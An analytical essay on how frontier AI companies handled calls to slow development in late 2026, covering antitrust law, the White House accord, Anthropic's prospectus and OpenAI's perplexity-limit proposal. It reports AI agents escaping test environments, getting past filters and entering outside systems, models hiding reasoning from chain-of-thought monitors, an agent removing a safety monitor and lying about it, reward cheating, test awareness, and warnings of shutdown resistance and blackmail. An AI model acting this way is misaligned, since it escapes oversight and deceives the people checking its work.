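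Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also adopt embedded evaluators. Musk posted "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis also supported the proposals. But Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's first worry, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

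Other leaders opposed the idea. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that each company should set its own pace because it faces "significant liability" if its models cause harm. But liability is much better at deterring ordinary accidents than catastrophes. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, dismissed talk of a pause and argued that progress in AI needs more powerful systems. Nvidia sells AI chips, and a slowdown might reduce demand for them.

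### What antitrust law would allow

Two people with knowledge of the matter told The New York Times that the companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed among themselves to slow down. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) had already described such concerns inside the laboratories and quoted Anthropic's request for official guidance on what safety cooperation the law permits.

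The relevant law, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Under the "rule of reason", American courts weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they treat a few kinds of agreement, including those between rivals to limit output, as illegal "per se", whatever the justification. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause looks much like an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

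Even under the more lenient test, a court might reject safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would make buildings dangerous. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was too dangerous for an industry. Felstead thinks a court might be kinder to AI companies, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought their products. But a company's lawyers would still have to warn of years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits by individual states.

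The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange a pause. Felstead's analysis supports this comparison:

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | Practical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides alone to pause | Low, because there is no agreement | Rivals may carry on |
| Each company signs its own contract with a shared auditor, whose tests can trigger pauses | Uncertain; one company's failed test still restricts another's output | Complicated, and still open to challenge |
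| Companies sign a formal agreement to pause | High; possibly illegal per se | Strongest commitment, but also the clearest evidence against them |
| A statute requires the pause | Largely disappears | Congress has to pass it |

So the features that would let companies trust a pause, such as a binding commitment, verification and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement. The law firm Holland & Knight reaches a similar view in *AI Pacing Agreements* and notes that embedded evaluators don't require rivals to coordinate. That makes Amodei's first step the easiest to take lawfully as well as the easiest to take alone. The firm also says a court would view an agreement to "collectively slow capability development" very differently from one to invest jointly in safety research while each company chooses its own timetable.

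Specialists disagree about the antitrust risk. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements that prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition, as Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reported. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies trapped themselves by calling for a slowdown when they could have proposed joint safety procedures and treated slower releases as a consequence.

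On 18 September four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI. They argued that the companies had illegally agreed, mostly on 12 September, to slow down, and that this made subscriptions worth less, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint relies on public statements. Amodei had written that some coordination would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one.

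The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, and public endorsements of the same goal by several executives are weak evidence of one. The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down on its own. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, shares some of the researchers' fear. He said that AI "will quickly spin out of human control and could kill us all" if profit-seeking companies control safety through private deals, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

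The companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, a formal opinion on whether the plan is legal, as ProMarket explains. An earlier Lawfare article recommends that regulators issue guidance placing good-faith safety work under the rule of reason. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether an industry-wide slowdown would be legal, according to The Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*.

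### Shares, China and the White House

Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing initial public offerings that could value each at well over $1 trillion. Investors would be paying mainly for future growth, and a company that slowed alone would have to explain to them why it was letting rivals take that growth. A slowdown by all the companies would hurt each one less, which is one reason their leaders preferred it. Reuters reported that month that OpenAI was considering a funding round at $1.5 trillion, about double its previous valuation. Talk of slowing had therefore not frightened investors away, perhaps because they did not believe a slowdown would happen.

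Chinese start-ups were another obstacle, because their models were already competitive. Amodei wanted to protect America's lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips, preventing model theft and stopping rivals from copying a model by training on its answers, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. If those measures worked, American companies could slow down without falling behind.

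They also make his third step harder, because he was asking for cooperation from a government whose progress he wanted to restrict. Chinese state media accused him of using Cold War tactics to preserve an American monopoly. China was also proposing its own safety rules, including security assessments and outside testing, so it isn't obvious that Chinese companies would use an American slowdown to race ahead without limits.

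President Trump said that any slowdown would only benefit China and called the alarm about AI a "hoax". He told reporters on 13 September that "negative forces" were warning of "things that won't happen". David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of using an antitrust exemption as a pretext for building a cartel. This opposition mattered more than ordinary political criticism because companies need the government's help to coordinate lawfully.

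Some members of Congress took the warnings more seriously. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, and Representative Ro Khanna called for a new regulatory agency. In June, Felstead had written that there was no sign of an imminent law requiring companies to stop at dangerous thresholds.

### The charge that the alarm is marketing

Coxon wrote that the fear was "not a marketing stunt", anticipating the view of many sceptics that AI companies describe their products as dangerous to make them sound powerful. His word alone isn't enough to settle the matter, but the private messages support his claim. Internal chat messages aren't usually written to promote a company, and an Anthropic scientist's admission that the company has no plan for superintelligence would do little to attract investors.

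Sincere fear can still be useful to a company. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* accuses Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", in which an industry's leaders shape the rules to keep competitors out. It compares him to a drug company that designs an approval process too expensive for generic drug makers, and objects in particular to restrictions on open-source models. Some critics quoted by ProMarket similarly think Anthropic exaggerated the security risk of Claude Mythos to avoid sharing the model.

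In August, Amodei had responded to the charge of regulatory capture by saying that Anthropic tried "very hard" to propose rules that would slow down the frontier companies themselves, and that the effect of regulation depended on its content (Fortune, 2026). He was right to distinguish between kinds of regulation, since embedded evaluators at the largest companies would place little burden on a start-up, while limits on open-source models could protect Anthropic from cheaper competition. The flaws that Mythos found in widely used software are also better evidence of its abilities than anything Anthropic said about them.

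Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a criticism that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. He agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but he points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares, and he doesn't think the industry should police itself. If everybody slows by the same amount, the leader keeps its lead. Amodei accepted part of this argument in his own proposals, since he wanted governments to require other frontier companies to have embedded evaluators.

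Other critics say that talk of extinction distracts from problems people already have, or that the benefits of AI for medicine and productivity outweigh the danger. By then the public was angry about the effect of AI on prices, jobs and education, and legislators have limited time. However, some of the events that alarmed staff were present harms too. AI agents had broken into real companies' computers, and on 9 September Anthropic disclosed another case of a Claude model entering an outside system without permission. Outside inspection of how companies train and test their models would help prevent such break-ins whether or not superintelligence is ever built.

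### After the promises to slow down

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay. The launch didn't break his promise, which excluded a halt and committed Anthropic only to evaluators, but it shows how little the first step restricts a company's releases.

On the weekend of 19–20 September, OpenAI's agents again escaped from a secure test environment, and the company paused training for a second time, Fortune reported. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run had got around an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then announced that it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only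 when it was confident in additional safeguards.

Unlike in August, OpenAI set no end date for this pause and announced it while it was still going on, so rivals could respond. Again, it acted alone and after a failure in its own systems.

On 28 September The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. OpenAI gave up a product just after its main rival had launched one, which is strong evidence that competitive pressure doesn't always determine what a company releases. But customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to hold the model back. The decision is weaker evidence of what the company would do with a model that obeyed its customers perfectly and could help one of them start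 a pandemic.

The next day Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is his preferred term for AI in general). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the commitments are voluntary and no court can enforce them.

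Trump's support for outside auditing was a change, since he had dismissed the executives' warnings two weeks earlier. The reported commitments cover how companies check their work and don't limit how fast they build. That may explain why Meta and Nvidia could sign even though Zuckerberg and Huang had opposed a coordinated slowdown. A voluntary accord also doesn't give companies the legal protection that a statute would. In November Amodei outlined a law that would include "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Companies could then slow down together by obeying the law instead of making a deal with one another.

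## Planning for a disaster and doubting release, October to December 2026

### Rehearsing the aftermath

Ten days after six companies signed the White House accord, Axios reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately rehearsing what would follow a catastrophe caused by AI, most likely a cyberattack on services such as banking, the internet or power (Curi, 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*). In these scenarios, voters who already distrusted AI would turn on the companies, their chief executives, and President Trump for his reluctance to regulate.

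The planners assumed that Democrats would gain power in the November midterm elections and move fast to shut down AI. They also expected a shutdown to be difficult, because many members of Congress know little about the technology, the economy now depends heavily on spending on data centres, and no new law could recall the models that people have already downloaded. Proposals at the time ranged from a ban on superintelligence to a compulsory "kill switch" for advanced AI, which had some support in both parties and in the industry.

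According to Curi, the planning focused on educating members of Congress. Executives saw no chance of regulation passing at the time, but they wanted to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster. Many insiders told her they expected a major event within six to 12 months. OpenAI said its exercises covered a range of scenarios, which were "not treated as inevitable", and Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI's statement doesn't contradict the insiders, because a company can rehearse an event that some of its staff expect without treating it as inevitable.

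Some security specialists are less alarmed. Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called Dario Amodei's September warning about a swarm of agents taking over the internet "far-fetched", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*.

Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* points out that many large companies run such exercises. A bank might rehearse a power failure to learn how soon it can reopen and who will call the regulator. The exercises Curi describes are mostly about public anger and legislation, so they resemble a lobbying strategy more than a bank's drill. A bank also doesn't usually expect its own products to cause the emergency within a year. But her article isn't evidence that the companies have no plans for limiting the damage. OpenAI had done ordinary crisis planning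 when it changed its procedure for serious alarms after the attack on Hugging Face.

Preparing laws in advance can serve the public, since legislators have to act quickly after a disaster and will probably use whatever drafts exist. It also lets the companies with the most to lose influence those drafts while few other people are paying attention. Executives who expect a disaster within a year, and no new law before then, apparently intend to keep competing in the meantime.

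It may also be hard to decide whom to blame. Curi describes a hacker from China who allegedly used AI tools, including models from DeepSeek, to steal data from tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. The hacker then asked Anthropic's Claude Code for help finding somewhere to sell it. If models from several companies contributed to a much larger attack, each company could blame the others' safeguards.

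### What Anthropic told investors

In its prospectus, published on 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that they could lose money even if its own models did no harm, because a serious incident involving "any frontier AI" could lead to a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses", according to the Associated Press report in Boston 25 News. This shared risk gives each company a financial reason to care about its rivals' safety, but it also weakens each company's reason to pay for its own, since rivals would bear part of the cost of its accidents.

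In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had raised the question of how Anthropic's lawyers at Wilson Sonsini would word the risk that "we might cause the end of civilization". The lawyers settled on a warning that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people built or ran it without enough safeguards and oversight. According to a paraphrase by Newsbeast, a Greek news site that drew partly on Politico, the filing attributes such warnings to researchers and policymakers, which lets Anthropic report the fear without saying how much it agrees.

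Anthropic also warned that models might resist being shut down or use blackmail to keep running, according to CBS News, and that a model which helps build its successor could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate". It doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* cites a September draft, seen by Reuters, in which Anthropic said that models may be aware they are being tested, and called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

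These admissions to investors mean that Anthropic may approve a release without knowing everything the model can do, or whether it behaved differently because it recognised a test. The company promised to keep checking models before release, but said it could not guarantee that its measures would work or that the rest of the industry would adopt similar ones, according to Newsbeast. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes Anthropic's warning that it may discover some abilities only after deployment, and then have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense".

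### Reading a legal warning

The extinction warning is nevertheless weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. Investors can sue a company that leaves out an important risk, but they seldom have grounds to sue over a warning that turns out to be unnecessary. A company would therefore include the warning whether its executives put the risk of extinction at 10% or 0.01%, especially if they had signed a public statement about extinction, as Amodei did in 2023. The State of AI, a small news site, argues that the warning carries more weight than Anthropic's earlier ones because management made it under legal liability. Liability gives readers good reason to trust that the prospectus includes the main dangers, but little evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks they are.

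The warning is much better evidence of what the lawyers thought Anthropic had to disclose. They evidently decided that a claim about human extinction, which most companies would find absurd, belonged in a document about the value of shares. They also thought investors should know that speaking about safety was itself a business risk. Newsbeast reported that Anthropic warned its public positions could lead to investigations, selective enforcement of rules, lost government contracts and unfavourable visa decisions for its staff. Anthropic said these positions had already drawn criticism from influential politicians and regulators. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, mentioned the Pentagon and Amodei's own reputation alongside human extinction in the headline.

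Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays the danger down. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats keeping models under control as mostly routine. He thinks Anthropic wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. The reported wording supports him, since no quoted passage gives a probability of extinction, even though Anthropic's Evan Hubinger had publicly put it at over 10% within a decade. But Hubinger was speaking for himself, and a company could hardly give investors an estimate that its own staff disagree about.

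The founders' letter at the front of the filing is better evidence of what they want people to think, because no rule required them to write it. They told investors that Anthropic existed in large part to help the world "realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers". David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that capability might outpace safety.

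### The cost of standing still

Anthropic also told investors why it could not easily stop. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have AI build better AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. This is compatible with the legal "speed limits" that Amodei proposed in November if they also bind Anthropic's rivals, but until such a law exists, the company has told shareholders to expect it to speed up. Mowshowitz also concludes that Anthropic will adopt embedded evaluators on its own but won't slow down unless the whole industry does.

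Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, which Mowshowitz considered disappointing. He thought Anthropic's models had been relatively weak in practical use that summer, and expected growth to recover after the release of Claude Opus 5.5. He also mentioned other possible causes, including seasonal demand and customers' dislike of Anthropic's rules on retaining their data. If he is even partly right about the models, Anthropic lost a lot of revenue by going a few months without a stronger one.

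It also has cloud computing agreements worth about $450 billion over seven to ten years, most of which it can't cancel, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Mowshowitz. Other totals are higher, partly because they count different commitments. A company that paused training would still have to pay for the chips it had rented for that purpose.

But Anthropic could afford a pause of some length. At the end of June it had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. If it spread the $450 billion evenly, it would owe between $45 billion and $64 billion a year, so its cash and investments would cover two to three years of payments even with no sales, and it would still be selling its existing models. In 2023 Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause, and by this rough measure it has done so. Anthropic's fear about pausing is that its rivals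 would use the time to get ahead.

The September draft gave no figure for spending on safety. It called the work "resource-intensive", said the returns were unclear, and noted that safety competed with computing power and staff for limited funds, according to Hindustan Times. Earlier that month, Anthropic had said that about 6% of the computing power used for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July.

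Ordinary shareholders have little power over any of this. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against its stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects. Directors could cite this duty in court to defend a costly delay, but it doesn't require them to delay. The founders hold their 50.1% of the votes through a single special share, and employees have shares that carry votes on a few matters. Mowshowitz reads these arrangements as letting founders and employees together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. He expects the trust to run the company only after enough founders have left, and considers it a good governance body rather than a safety body. So the decision to hold back a dangerous model would depend mainly on the people who already run Anthropic.

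Anthropic planned to list on 16 November, according to press reports, and had gone public by 24 November. By the end of September, Sam Altman had signalled that OpenAI would not go ahead with its own listing while safety risks were mounting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). As a private company, OpenAI does not have to explain every delay to the stock market, but it still depends on investors for money.

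### Models that staff think should never be released

Mills reported on 24 November that staff had doubts about releasing the strongest models. The doubts followed results that had shocked researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model had helped prove hundreds of other results. According to Mills's sources, models that had advanced this quickly were also difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests.

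One worry is that reinforcement learning can reward a model for cheating, as OpenAI found after the attack on Hugging Face. A more capable model finds more ways to cheat, including ways around its own safeguards, so the training method that improves the model can also make it less trustworthy.

The other worry is that researchers are becoming less able to see how models reach their decisions. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a monitor can read it for signs of cheating. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning altogether or wrote a "cover story" to satisfy the monitor. The two problems can make each other worse. If a company punishes a model whenever its written reasoning mentions cheating, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it.

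Mills quotes no test results, but the companies have publicly supported parts of this account. Anthropic told investors that its models' awareness of tests limits its safety assessments. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* reports that OpenAI said in October that an agent running GPT-6 Astra had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that the main methods of checking models' aims would probably become even less reliable. The technical worries are therefore much better supported than the claim that "many" employees want to end public releases.

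Staff disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problems could be fixed, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. The main proposals would deal with different risks:

| Option | What it would mainly reduce | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Use the strongest models only inside the company | Misuse by customers; copying by rivals | Escapes, sabotage of research, and a few people controlling the most powerful AI |
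| Sell narrow products for business, science or mathematics | Misuse outside those fields | The same internal risks, and users who find ways around the limits |
| Stop training stronger models | New dangers from that company's models | Models that already exist, and rivals who carry on |

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that the company's responsibility began in training, that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. Neither company denied in its published reply that employees had these fears. The delay is the most concrete evidence in either reply, but Anthropic did not name the model or say how long the delay lasted.

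The attack on Hugging Face supports Anthropic's point, because OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage. An internal model may also have access to the company's code, chips and unfinished successors, which no customer has. It gets less outside scrutiny than a model on sale, whose faults thousands of users and independent researchers can report, and outsiders may not know that it exists.

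Withholding a model can also speed up the company that withholds it. The company can use the chips that would have served the model to customers to build the next one. Its engineers can still use the withheld model, as Anthropic's did with Mythos Preview, while rivals and the public have only older systems. The lost revenue will matter eventually, but a company with Anthropic's savings could keep withholding models for a long time.

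A company could therefore refuse to release a model out of real caution and still widen its lead. Rivals who suspected this might speed up their own work, as OpenAI reportedly did in 2022 after rumours of Anthropic's unreleased chatbot. They could treat the decision as a slowdown only if they knew how the company was using the model. Some of Mills's sources feared instead that executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks and would put profits first.

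### OpenAI publishes its perplexity scores

Two days before Mills's report, OpenAI published figures that companies normally keep secret. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity and agree on limits based partly on that measure. Altman called the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Testers record the probability it gave to the token that did come next. To get the log-perplexity, they average the natural logarithms of the recorded probabilities and reverse the sign. Perplexity is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the log-perplexity.

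Suppose a passage has four tokens and a model gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Their negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39, which average 1.04. The perplexity is 2.83, so the model was about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

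OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. The table gives OpenAI's log-perplexity figures and the perplexity calculated from them, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
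| Recent models | below 0.80 | below 2.23 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| An unnamed model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems |
| Expected later | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Unknown |

Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" in the lowest range but wrote that he didn't know what they would be, and that OpenAI might not be testing for them. He called it "deeply surreal" to watch one mathematical question after another get answered in a company Slack thread. He thought something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027, with AI finding simple improvements that people had missed for years. He doubted that alignment and monitoring work would keep up. OpenAI attributed most of its rapid progress in 2026 to earlier research and investment in computing power, though AI had already contributed meaningfully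 to the design of its newest models.

He therefore proposed that developers agree on a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to go beyond it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a definite milestone. His example was a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. After reaching the milestone, they would agree on the next limit. He also wanted shared rules for evaluating such models by the time anyone first used them, including internally.

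The companies base the capability thresholds in their safety frameworks on particular attacks they fear, whereas a perplexity limit would apply before anybody knew what the model could do. Such a limit is useful if models recognise tests and new abilities appear without warning, because a company doesn't have to predict a particular danger to stop. But it may stop a harmless model or allow a dangerous one. The critic Eliezer Yudkowsky observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores, and Pachocki himself wrote that this had not been clear in advance.

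### Problems with a perplexity limit

Companies can't yet compare their scores. Mint explains that perplexity is comparable when testers use the same text and divide it into tokens in the same way. Suppose two equally good models predict the same page, and the negative log probabilities add up to 100 for each. If one company divides the page into 100 tokens and the other divides it into 125, their models score 1.00 and 0.80. That gap is almost as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and OpenAI's recent models.

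Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this problem, but the companies would also need a common text. Code from OpenAI's private collection is a poor choice because its models have probably seen similar code in training. Rivals could also train on the code if OpenAI gave it to them. Pachocki acknowledged the difficulty but thought companies willing to be open could find fair ways to compare models. According to PYMNTS, a financial news site, Microsoft's AI chief objected that the scores were not directly comparable, and Google DeepMind researchers said a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

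A more serious problem is that perplexity measures a model after pretraining, before reinforcement learning and the other later stages that provide much of its capability. The graph in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later training and teaching models to reason. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

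A limit would also give companies a reason to put more effort into those later stages. Developers normally want the best score they can get, but under a cap they would want a powerful model to look mediocre. They could do that by making their gains through reinforcement learning, the same technique that worries Mills's sources. Pachocki proposed using other measurements alongside perplexity, which could prevent this, but he did not say which ones.

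No one knows the lowest possible score either. Some text is unpredictable even in principle, so no model can reach zero. If the lowest achievable log-perplexity on OpenAI's code were 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38% of the avoidable error. If it were 0.30, the same fall would remove only 13%. A tiny change in the score near the minimum could therefore represent a large gain in ability, so a limit would have to be very precise. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies extinction risk, also worried that the shape of OpenAI's graph might result from how the company took the measurements. Mowshowitz doubted this but noted that the sample of code was small.

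Pachocki did not name a first limit, a date or an outside body to check the scores. He also did not say who would decide when monitoring had improved enough to go further. If each company decided for itself, it would be judging its own work, as it does under its safety framework.

### What the scores tell rivals

Pachocki wrote that the figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. The 2013 race model gives some reason to worry about publishing them, because knowing how close a rival is can lead teams to take greater risks. A company just behind OpenAI might see from the graph that it could catch up by hurrying. The range of 0.68 to 0.70 also gives every laboratory a target, because OpenAI has said that something important may happen there. A company that knew it was well ahead might relax, but OpenAI didn't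 get anyone else's scores in return, so it learned nothing about its lead.

The figures could still make a future agreement easier to trust. If OpenAI promised to stay above 0.70, regular scores from an outside evaluator could show rivals that it was doing so. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, that kind of knowledge generally helps, but the November figures don't yet provide it. OpenAI chose the text, ran the measurements and decided when to publish. It reported how far its models had advanced without promising to hold them there. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit in September could take the measurements during training, when a rival could still respond.

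Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, welcomed the publication and hoped that other companies would follow. The first reports did not mention any other developer agreeing to Pachocki's proposal, and on 30 November Mowshowitz was still urging Anthropic and Google to publish their own scores. He wrote that Anthropic had said it preferred tests of capability but had not named a specific alternative. Anthropic now has public shareholders, so any score it published would reach investors and OpenAI at the same time.
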